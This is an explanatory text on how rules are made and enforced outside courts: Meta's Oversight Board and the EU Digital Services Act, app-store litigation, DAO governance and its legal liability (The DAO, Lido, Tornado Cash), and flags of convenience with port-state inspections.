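Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, and the Board reports that Meta has done so. The Board's wider recommendations do not bind Meta, which only has to answer them publicly. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. But in the annual report's own breakdown, published evidence showed that by August 2025 Meta had fully implemented 60 of 317 recommendations and partly implemented another 47, about a third in total. Most of the rest of the 75% is work in progress or changes that Meta reported without publishing proof.

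Some changes that Meta made on the Oversight Board's advice reached far more people than a ruling on a single case could. For example, Meta began letting users avoid a strike for a first minor offence by completing a short lesson on the rules, and nearly 3 million people started one in the first three months of 2025.

Meta's Oversight Board has little say when the company rewrites its rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hate speech and ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. The Board could only criticise the changes afterwards. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that Meta would respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days.

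Meta cannot take back money it has already given the Oversight Board's trust, but it can stop giving more. In 2026 it considered abandoning the Board before agreeing to give it another $13 million, enough to run until at least 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*.

Meta's Oversight Board took more than five years to rule on Meta's approach to banning accounts, probably the penalty users fear most. Meta had referred the case of an Instagram user with 70,000 followers who threatened a journalist. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board upheld the ban in June 2026 but had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans. Over 750 people had sent comments, many complaining that Meta gave no explanation or that they had no way to appeal. The Board has since accepted another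 case, about an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

### Is this contract, law or government?

Lawyers can describe platform governance as ordinary contract. Users accept the terms when they sign up, and the platform may stop serving anyone who breaks them. But a court may find those terms unfair. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could ban speech that German law allowed, but struck out terms that let it delete posts and block accounts without informing users and giving them a chance to respond.

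Klonick (2018) argues in *The New Governors* that platforms resemble governments more than contract and the other usual legal comparisons suggest. Platforms have detailed rules that they revise regularly, trained people who apply those rules, and ways for outsiders to influence them, but little direct accountability to their users. According to Jotwell's review of her article, this matters so much in the United States because the Constitution prevents the government from punishing most hate speech and harassment, so platforms make rules that the state could not make even if it had more time.

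A 2018 post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization took up Klonick's phrase but likened Facebook to authoritarian states, which may consult their citizens and follow legal forms while their rulers keep the final decision. The Oversight Board, created later, fits the comparison fairly well, because its decisions on individual posts bind Meta but it can only advise on the rules.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor, objected in the Harvard Law Review in 2022 to treating moderation as a series of court cases. She argued that platforms make huge numbers of decisions by software, so their most important choices are how to design the system and which errors to risk. Klonick replied in 2023 that Douek was attacking a straw man. The Board's record mostly supports Douek, because 65 rulings a year change very little unless they change the software or the policy behind it.

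*Free Speech Is a Triangle* adds that the older model of speech regulation included only governments and speakers, whereas companies now stand between them. A government can therefore try to control speech by pressuring companies instead of speakers.

### Reasons and appeals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to almost all platforms since February 2024, lets them write most of their own rules. But it requires them to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and all but the smallest must offer a free appeal that is not decided by software alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body certified by a national regulator, though its decisions do not bind the platform.

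By February 2026, users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal appeals, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Some platforms offered appeals before the Digital Services Act, so not all of these can be attributed to it. The European Commission calculated that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. That figure overstates how far private rules have displaced the law, because platforms usually remove fraud, which is illegal, under their own terms too.

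Settlement bodies are much smaller but growing quickly. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, which began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). It issued over 16,800 decisions. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that the centre disagreed with the platform in 74% of the nearly 5,000 decisions where it could examine the content. Users chose which decisions to contest, so the platforms' overall error rate is much lower.

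In 10,000 other cases, most of them about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 account bans in the year to March 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*. The Centre does not receive consistent data on what happens after it rules. RTÉ reported that, up to August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the decisions it responded to, so a user who wins by default may still be banned. The penalty also stays in force while the case goes on.

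The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, came after a two-year process (Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). X's violations concerned paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July for failing to deal properly with the risk of illegal products. AliExpress was expected to appeal (Mondaq, *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers*). None of these fines was for denying a user reasons or an appeal.

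For ordinary users, the Act has mostly added review after the platform has acted. This review has restored millions of posts and accounts, but it has not made platforms wait before they remove anything or change a rule. The fines may matter more in the long run, because they target how platforms staff and design their systems.

### Court orders on app stores

American courts have gone further with app stores by changing the stores' rules. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to its game Fortnite, which avoided Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed the game from its App Store the same day. In September 2021 a federal judge sided with Apple on most points but ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024, and Apple then charged up to 27% on those purchases, which left developers little reason to offer them.

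In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and banned any commission on such purchases. Fortnite returned to American iPhones the next month, almost five years after Apple had removed it. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said Apple could seek some fee. Epic also beat Google before a jury in 2023, and a judge ordered Google to allow rival app stores in its own.

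These orders took some control over payments and distribution away from Apple and Google, which the Digital Services Act's appeals could not have done. They did not slow the platforms' everyday decisions, and Apple can still remove an app within hours. Epic could afford to litigate for five years, but a small developer that lost access to iPhone users would probably have gone out of business long before the judge ruled.

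## Can a decentralized autonomous organization escape the courts?

Apple could remove Fortnite from its App Store in a day because Apple controls the store's software. Supporters of blockchains want software that no company controls. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep at once, each checking the others, so that no single operator can change an entry. Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also run smart contracts, programs that hold assets and move them when coded conditions are met. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that runs shared funds or software through smart contracts and votes by holders of its tokens, which are digital units that people buy and sell much as they do shares.

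In theory, a DAO can perform all three tasks of law without the state. Its founders and members write the rules and vote on what to do, and a program carries out the result.

### From proposal to payment

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, has a typical system. Suppose a programmer wants Compound's token holders to pay her $50,000 to check the service's code. Under the rules in force in 2024, the process had five steps:

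1. Someone with at least 25,000 tokens, or the backing of holders with that many, submits a proposal. It contains the payment instruction itself, written in code.
2. After about two days for review, holders vote for about three days. Each token carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes to someone else.
3. The proposal passes if more tokens vote for it than against it and at least 400,000 vote for it.
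4. A program holds the approved instruction for two days, so that anyone who objects can take their money out first.
5. Anyone can then trigger the instruction, and the program pays her.

This takes about a week. The programmer does not have to trust a treasurer to release the money or ask a court to order the payment, because Compound's program, like eBay, already holds the money.

The program can only move assets that people have put into it. It cannot make the programmer work carefully or seize her car if she does not. Many DAOs vote on a separate website and rely on a few people with digital keys to carry out the result, so their members still have to trust the key holders.

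### The DAO of 2016

The most famous DAO was called The DAO. Slock.it, a German company, wrote its code and launched it in April 2016 as an investment fund without managers. Buyers exchanged ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Within a month The DAO held about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, then worth about $150 million.

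Investors who disliked the majority's choices could leave through a "split", which moved their share into a separate fund. This procedure was flawed because the program paid out the ether before recording the withdrawal.

Suppose an investor is entitled to 10 ether. The DAO's program sends the 10 and then reduces the investor's balance to zero. But the recipient can be another program, written to request another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrives. The balance is still 10, so The DAO pays again. After 20 rounds the investor has 200 ether. If The DAO's program had reduced the balance first, the second request would have failed.

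Programmers had publicly described this kind of flaw in early June, and Slock.it had assured investors that their money was safe. On 17 June 2016, someone used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million to $70 million, into a new fund. The DAO's rules required the money to stay there for several weeks before that person could spend it.

The DAO could not easily protect its ether, because an ordinary proposal needed at least two weeks of debate. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers then proposed new software that would transfer all The DAO's ether, including what the taker held, to a contract from which investors could withdraw it.

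An informal vote of ether holders in July produced about 87% support, but holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part, and a single account cast around a quarter of the votes in favour. The vote was not binding, and the decision lay with the people who ran Ethereum's computers. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of them adopted the new software, which let investors recover their money.

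Some operators refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. On that ledger the taker still owned the ether.

### Is code law?

The phrase "code is law" comes from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to mean that software controls what people can do online much as law does. Blockchain supporters later used it to make the stronger claim that whatever a program permits is legitimate and final.

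The DAO's published terms came close to that claim, since they gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. The day after the attack, an anonymous letter, supposedly from the person who took the ether, relied on those terms to argue that the writer had only used a feature of the program, and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether back. That argument is correct if code is law in the strong sense.

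Most of Ethereum's users evidently disagreed. They thought the investors had agreed to something other than what the program allowed, and they corrected the result, as a judge might correct a drafting mistake in a contract. But the process had no rules of evidence, no hearing for the taker and no right of appeal. Critics of the rewrite pointed out that if a majority could reverse one transaction, it could reverse any other.

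Ethereum's users did not routinely reverse losses as they had for the DAO's investors. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Holders voted the next spring on whether to rescue the owners, and 55% opposed it, so the ether stayed frozen. The DAO had more investors, and their loss threatened a much larger share of the currency.

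American judges have recently given the phrase some support. In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from automated traders, which made money by spotting other people's large orders and buying just ahead of them. The brothers placed eight orders as bait and saw the traders' purchases early by submitting a form with two fields falsely set to zero. They then replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the traders had just bought.

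Prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud, and in November 2025 a jury could not agree on a verdict. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), which summarises a CoinDesk report, explains why Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them a year later. Fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim. The brothers promised nothing by placing an order in a public queue, and the software that received their false form never checked the fields they had falsified. She also noted that Ethereum had no terms of use. Her ruling is narrower than "code is law", because she applied an ordinary criminal statute and stressed that she was not judging the brothers' morals.

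### Who controls the vote?

In July 2024 a group of Compound token holders proposed to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Holders voted only about 13% of the 10 million tokens, although opponents had warned for weeks that the proposal was a raid on the treasury. At the token's price then, another $2.3 million worth of votes against the proposal would have defeated it. The group's leader later gave up the transfer in return for a proposed scheme to pay holders a share of Compound's income.

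Low turnout matters more when a few people own most of the tokens. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, estimated in 2022 that in ten large DAOs fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, a 2023 study of 21 DAOs, Rainer Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten participants controlled a majority of the votes in 17 of them. These counts are imperfect, because one account may hold the tokens of thousands of an exchange's customers and one person may own many accounts. But the pattern is too strong for such errors to explain.

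Borrowed money can also buy control of a DAO's votes. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds and used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a currency. The borrower approved a proposal to send themselves the treasury, repaid the loan and kept nearly $80 million. Compound's review period prevents this, because only tokens that people held before voting began count. But Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that let a large enough majority act after a single day.

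Ordinary companies also have dominant shareholders and low voter turnout, but company law lets minority shareholders sue directors or controlling owners who abuse their position. A DAO's code gives minority members no such remedy, and some have gone to court to seek one.

Crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun sued World Liberty Financial, a project linked to the Trump family, in April 2026. He alleges that it froze his tokens and removed his voting rights, and calls it "a dictatorship wearing the mask of a DAO". World Liberty denies his accusations and has sued him for defamation. According to Sun's account of a hearing, reported in CryptoPotato's *Justin Sun Scores Court Win Against World Liberty Financial*, a judge kept his individual claims in open court, although the company wanted private arbitration.

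### Facts outside the ledger

A smart contract can read only what is on its blockchain. Suppose the grain dealer and the mill had put the $10,000 for the maize into a smart contract that would pay the dealer if the maize arrived dry. The blockchain would have no record of whether it did, so a person, panel or program, called an oracle, would have to report it. The dealer would no longer have to trust the mill to pay, but both parties would have to trust the oracle. They could choose a sensor in the lorry, an inspector or an arbitrator, but any of these could report wrongly, through error or bribery.

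Some services let token holders act as the oracle. Kleros, founded in 2017, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. In theory, each juror expects the others to choose the honest answer and so chooses it too. But the payment rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so a juror who expects the others to get a case wrong does better by voting with them.

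Such a vote is also vulnerable when the dispute is worth more than the votes needed to decide it. If half the votes cost $5 million, buying them is not worthwhile in a dispute over $10,000, but it is in one over $50 million. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket had to settle about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. Polymarket relied on a vote by holders of a separate token, UMA. One holder cast about a quarter of the votes, and the result was yes although no agreement had been signed. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was unexpected but gave no refunds.

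Even an oracle that only reports prices can be exploited. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg multiplied the price of the token of Mango Markets, a lending DAO, by buying large amounts of it. The oracle accurately reported the inflated price, and Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million against his tokens. The DAO's members then voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest, and promised not to seek criminal charges.

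The vote could not bind prosecutors, who charged Eisenberg that December. A jury convicted him in 2024, but in May 2025 a judge overturned the verdict, partly because the trial was held in the wrong district. The judge also found, much as Judge Clarke later did, that prosecutors had not proved a false statement, since Mango had no rule against what Eisenberg did.

### Who answers for a DAO?

The American government's first formal response was a report on The DAO that the SEC published in July 2017. According to a later release (SEC 2026), the agency applied the Supreme Court's *Howey* test, under which an investment of money in a common enterprise is a security if the investors expect profits from the efforts of others. Holders of The DAO's tokens could vote, but the SEC thought they depended on Slock.it and on the "curators" it had chosen to screen proposals. It concluded that the tokens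 were securities, so the sellers should have registered them or qualified for an exemption. The SEC brought no charges, so no judge reviewed this conclusion.

In two cases about the same group, courts first had to decide whether a DAO could be sued at all. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZx, a service for trading with borrowed cryptocurrency, through a company called bZeroX. In August 2021 they handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and dissolved the company. According to the law firm Proskauer, the founders had claimed that the DAO would "insulate" bZx from regulators. They were trying to avoid the law itself, and speed had little to do with the move.

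The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the founders in September 2022 and sued Ooki DAO the same day. It accused the DAO of offering trades illegally and failing to check customers' identities. The CFTC had to deliver the court papers to the DAO, which had no office, so the agency submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. After industry groups objected, the judge ordered the CFTC to deliver the papers to the two founders as well.

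Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment, accepting the CFTC's version of the facts without hearing the other side. Matsumura and Hopkins explain in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association because token holders could vote to change the code, suspend trading and direct funds. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000, banned further violations and ordered the website taken down.

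A default judgment is a weak precedent, but the DAO went undefended partly because of its design, since anyone who came forward to speak for it risked personal liability. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because the agency had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. If two people held the same number of tokens and only one had voted, only the voter would be liable.

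The second case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, followed a theft in November 2021, when a hacker tricked a bZx developer with a fraudulent email and took about $55 million. The DAO's members approved a compensation plan that consisted partly of "debt tokens", but some of the customers who had lost money sued instead, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and that its members had been negligent. California law treats people who run a business together for profit as partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

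Partners are personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. The victims of a $55 million loss could demand the full amount from someone with a thousandth of the tokens, rather than a proportional share of $55,000.

In March 2023 the judge let the partnership claim proceed. Token holders could propose and vote on spending, and could vote to share out the treasury. The defendants objected that this was a "radical expansion" of the law, and the judge replied that the founders had chosen not to register a company. He dismissed the claims against two companies because they owned no tokens, and against Bean because the court had no jurisdiction over him. Kistner and two investment firms remained as defendants. The customers had supposedly accepted terms of use that limited their rights, but the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground because the link to the terms was in small print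 at the bottom of the page.

### The Lido case

Lido, a much larger DAO, lets people pool their ether to earn a share of the rewards Ethereum pays for helping to run its network. Duane Morris' *The DAO of Liability* (2024) reports, citing a complaint against Lido, that it was handling more than $30 billion at a time. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens in 2023, lost money and sued on behalf of all such buyers, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities and that Lido was a partnership. His *Amended Complaint* (2024) also named four investment firms as defendants, including Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm.

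Lido did not appear in court. To prevent another default judgment, a company called Dolphin appeared and argued that Lido was only software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, quotes his view that Lido's alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people". According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, held votes and had hired more than 70 employees. Chhabria kept three of the four investment firms in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in managing Lido or intended to. He dismissed the fourth because the complaint had too little evidence of its involvement.

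Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Duane Morris warned members that even minimal involvement could make them partners. In DL News' *Why a16z's uproar over the Lido DAO ruling is 'overblown'*, Nathan van der Heyden of Aragon, which makes tools for DAOs, replied that the judge had only let the lawsuit go ahead. Van der Heyden is right about the ruling's legal effect. Chhabria assumed the tokens were securities because nobody disputed it at that stage, and he put off deciding exactly who belonged to the partnership until the parties had gathered evidence. But defendants with money often settle rather than risk a trial, so a ruling like this can change behaviour even though it doesn't decide the case.

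The concentration of tokens also affects who is at risk of liability. Coinspeaker reported that founders and early investors held 64% of Lido's tokens. If that is roughly right, a judge could eventually limit the partnership to a small group that ran the business and exclude small holders.

The organization was meant to do without courts, but the defence later asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration. The court refused in September 2025 because the request came only after many months of litigation (Duane Morris, 2025).

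### Code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is the best test of whether a state can reach software itself. It is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Some people use mixers for ordinary privacy, and thieves use them to hide stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. According to Treasury figures cited by the law firm Willkie (2025), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million that the North Korean group Lazarus had stolen.

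In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change its main contracts. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning those contracts. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that contracts nobody can change, own or stop others from using are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling did not protect the developers. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, with running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, laundering money and evading sanctions. They argued that he knew criminals were using the service and profited from it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set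 26 April 2027 for a second trial on those two charges. She has not yet decided whether to overturn the conviction, which carries up to five years in prison according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, and he appealed.

The DeFi Education Fund told Judge Failla that upholding Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others later misuse, the Crypto Valley Journal (2026) reports. Prosecutors respond that Storm did more than publish code, since he and his partners also ran the website through which most customers used it. They disagree over how much a developer must do after publication to become the operator of a business.

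The same judge was more lenient towards Uniswap, an exchange where anyone can list a token without approval. Buyers of fraudulent tokens there sued the company that developed it, its founder and its investors. Failla dismissed the case for good in March 2026. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Exchange Uniswap Prevails In High-Profile Rug Pull Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she compared Uniswap to a bank that unknowingly handles a money launderer's transactions. The buyers had not adequately shown that the company knew of the frauds or actively helped them. Prosecutors say knowledge is also what distinguishes Storm, so the two cases conflict less than they first appear to.

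### Legal wrappers

DAO members who worry that a court will treat them as partners, even though they never agreed to be, can register a legal entity, known in the industry as a wrapper. The entity can sign contracts, open a bank account and own the treasury. A customer who wins a lawsuit against it can generally collect only from its assets, not from individual members.

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that let DAOs register as limited liability companies. In 2024 it added a form designed for large, scattered groups, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. An association needs at least 100 members, who can join by holding a token. It can run a business but must spend the profits on its common purpose. It can pay members reasonable amounts for work, such as writing code, but cannot pay them dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025.

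Matsumura and Hopkins also mention insurance for token holders and suggest that holders keep their tokens in a limited liability company of their own. Proskauer notes that some state laws for DAOs impose heavier duties than ordinary company law.

A wrapper gives a DAO protection but reduces its independence, because the wrapper has a name and usually an address where plaintiffs and regulators can send legal papers. American CryptoFed DAO, a Wyoming company, voluntarily tried to register its tokens with the SEC in September 2021. The SEC accused it of misleading and incomplete disclosures, started proceedings against it and then refused to let it withdraw one of its filings. Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Briefing* (2026) reports that the SEC dropped the proceedings in February 2026, more than four years after they began, without deciding whether the tokens were securities.

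### Regulators look for control

On 17 March 2026 the SEC, joined by the CFTC, issued an interpretation of how securities law applies to cryptocurrencies. It does not treat a "digital commodity" as a security in itself. The term covers tokens that get their value from the working of a software system and from supply and demand, when no "central party" has operational, economic or voting control of the system. The law firm Chapman complained that the interpretation did not fully explain how the lack of a central party related to its separate definition of decentralization.

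The SEC's staff answered part of this question on 2 November, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026) summarises their three answers. Unaffiliated token holders who vote in a broad system generally do not form a central party unless they have agreed to act together. Someone who can restrict access or change the rules alone does have central control. The third answer distinguishes a "functional" system, in which people can use the token for its intended purpose, from a "decentralized" one, which runs without anyone in control. The staff added that the facts of each case matter, and their answers do not bind the SEC or the courts.

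Under this reasoning, ten strangers who hold most of a DAO's tokens would probably not be a central party, but an organised bloc like the one at Compound might be. The test will be hard to apply where large holders know one another and vote the same way without a formal agreement.

Giving members of a decentralized autonomous organization more power makes their tokens less likely to count as securities but makes the members more likely to count as partners. In 2017 the SEC thought The DAO's tokens were securities because its voters had too little influence and so relied on others. In the bZx and Lido cases, California judges thought token holders might have enough influence to be partners. The 2026 interpretation applies only to securities law, so it could weaken claims like Samuels's, which depend on the token being a security, but not a negligence claim like the one over the bZx theft.

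Only Congress can settle the matter in a way that outlasts a change of SEC leadership. The CLARITY Act, a bill to divide supervision of cryptocurrency between the SEC and the CFTC, passed the House in July 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) describes a later version under which the SEC would have to look at actual control of a system when deciding whether people were acting together. On 15 September 2026 the bill failed to advance in the Senate, with 49 votes for and 50 against; it needed 60. Four Republicans joined every Democrat in opposing it, according to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis, made a motion that allows another vote.

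Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The Crypto Valley Journal reports that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen consider progress unlikely for the next two years. The SEC had proposed its own rules in August, including a conditional exemption for some tokens. Another administration could change those rules, as this one changed its predecessor's approach.

### What the courts could reach

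Courts have mostly reached DAOs through identifiable people. Storm faces prison, and Kistner had to defend himself because he allegedly held tokens when the theft happened. Companies are even better targets for a plaintiff because they have money and employees and cannot easily disappear. Samuels's best chance of collecting anything is from the investment firms, whose enthusiastic press releases and tweets about Lido became evidence that they were partners.

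Websites matter because most customers never deal with a smart contract directly. Ooki's software could keep running after the court ordered its site taken down, but customers would need technical skill to use it without the site. Use of Tornado Cash also fell sharply after the sanctions, although its contracts continued to work.

How hard assets are to seize depends on who can move them. In August 2022 Circle, the American company behind a token pegged to the dollar, froze about $75,000 of the token at Tornado Cash addresses. No company can freeze ether or bitcoin this way, but officials can seize them if they obtain the owner's secret keys. In February 2022 American officials seized about 94,000 stolen bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, after decrypting a file of keys in a suspect's online storage.

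A DAO could close off all these routes if its members stayed anonymous, its code could never change, and it had no website, employees or bank account. But then it could not repair a flaw like the one in The DAO, hire someone to check its code, or sign a contract with anyone who wanted an identifiable party to sue.

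## What do firms gain by moving to a lenient jurisdiction?

A DAO that registers in Wyoming accepts a state's law but chooses which state. Shipowners have done the same for about a century with flags of convenience, registering ships in states with which they have little real connection, usually for lighter rules or taxes. Choosing a jurisdiction differs from the private rule-making of diamond dealers or cotton merchants because a government still makes the rules and can enforce them.

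### How a ship gets its flag

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and on the high seas it is generally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. That state sets the rules on safety and crew, and must check that the ship follows them.

Suppose a Greek family buys a cargo ship from a Japanese owner and wants to fly Liberia's flag. Its lawyers set up a Liberian company to own the ship, which also makes the family harder to identify. They send the registry proof of the purchase, proof that the ship has left the Japanese register, evidence of insurance, and safety certificates from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships. Registration can take a day or two, and the ship never has to visit Liberia. An American company runs the register from Virginia and shares the fees with the Liberian government.

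Owners first chose these flags for various reasons. In 1922 an American line moved two passenger ships to Panama's flag so it could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, other American owners used the same flag to carry supplies to Britain, because neutrality laws kept American ships out of the war zone. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped set up Liberia's register in 1948 for owners who disliked Panama's fees and unstable politics. In 1990, as civil war spread in Liberia, the company running its register began managing one for the Marshall Islands.

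These three registers are now the largest in the world. At the start of 2026, ships under Liberia's flag could carry 447 million tons, those under Panama's 350 million and those under the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, the three had about 44% of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons. Greek owners control more capacity than those of any other country, but 88% of it was under foreign flags, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

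### Lower taxes and cheaper crews

Open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, usually charge a fee based on the ship's size and do not tax its profits. If a ship makes a profit of $4 million a year, a 25% profits tax would cost its owner $1 million, while the fee might be $30,000. This advantage has shrunk because many European countries now let shipping companies pay a small tax based on tonnage instead of a tax on profits.

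Crew costs matter more for many owners. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that a crew cost about $13,700 a day on an American-flagged ship and $2,600 on a comparable foreign-flagged one, a difference of about $4 million a year. American law requires mostly American crews on American ships, whereas open registers let owners hire from almost anywhere. The gap is smaller for countries with lower wages or looser rules on nationality.

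Some of the savings come at the crew's expense. Under the international definition, an owner abandons a crew by failing to send them home, leaving them without food and other support, or cutting ties with them, which includes not paying them for two months. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025 (ITF (2026)). Of those ships, 82% flew flags that the federation classes as flags of convenience, although it estimates that only 30% of merchant ships do.

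The ITF has campaigned against these flags since 1948 and draws up the list of them, so its comparison warrants some caution. Its figures also show that abandonment rates vary widely among open registers. In 2025 owners abandoned 17 ships under Liberia's flag and 21 under Palau's, but Liberia had about 5,600 ships and Palau only 565, so Palau's rate was about twelve times as high. Panama had the most cases of any flag, 68, but its rate was less than a quarter of Palau's.

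The rules require flag states to ensure that owners have insurance to pay and repatriate abandoned crews. The ITF lists the insurer as unknown for 192 of the 410 ships. The crews were owed $25.8 million, of which the union recovered $16.5 million.

### The "genuine link"

Governments tried to prevent registration of this kind. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea repeated the phrase, but neither treaty defined the term. An earlier draft of the 1958 treaty would have let other countries refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was missing, but the negotiating states removed that sanction.

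Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and claimed that the ship had no genuine link with that country. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the genuine-link requirement was meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and did not give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A 1986 UN treaty would have required flag states to have some role in a ship's ownership or crew, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect.

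The countries that might have enforced a strict rule had little reason to do so. Their own shipowners used the open registers, and their importers benefited from cheap shipping.

### Ports take back control

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under Liberia's flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France could do little about Liberia's register, but it could inspect ships that entered French ports. In 1982 fourteen maritime authorities, most of them in western Europe, signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). They agreed to inspect foreign ships for compliance with international safety, pollution and labour rules, whether or not the flag state enforced them, and to share the results.

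The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, including Canada. Inspectors check a ship's papers and condition. If they find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them, and repeated detentions can get it banned from all members' ports. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 and still well above its pre-pandemic level.

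The Paris MoU also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, based on three years of results for every flag with at least 30 inspections. The calculation starts from the assumption that inspectors will detain 7% of ships. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

The square root allows for chance, so a few bad results do not put a small register on the black list. A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit is on the white list, and one with more than the upper limit is on the black list. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections. Its limits were 369 and 433, so it is on the white list.

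| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

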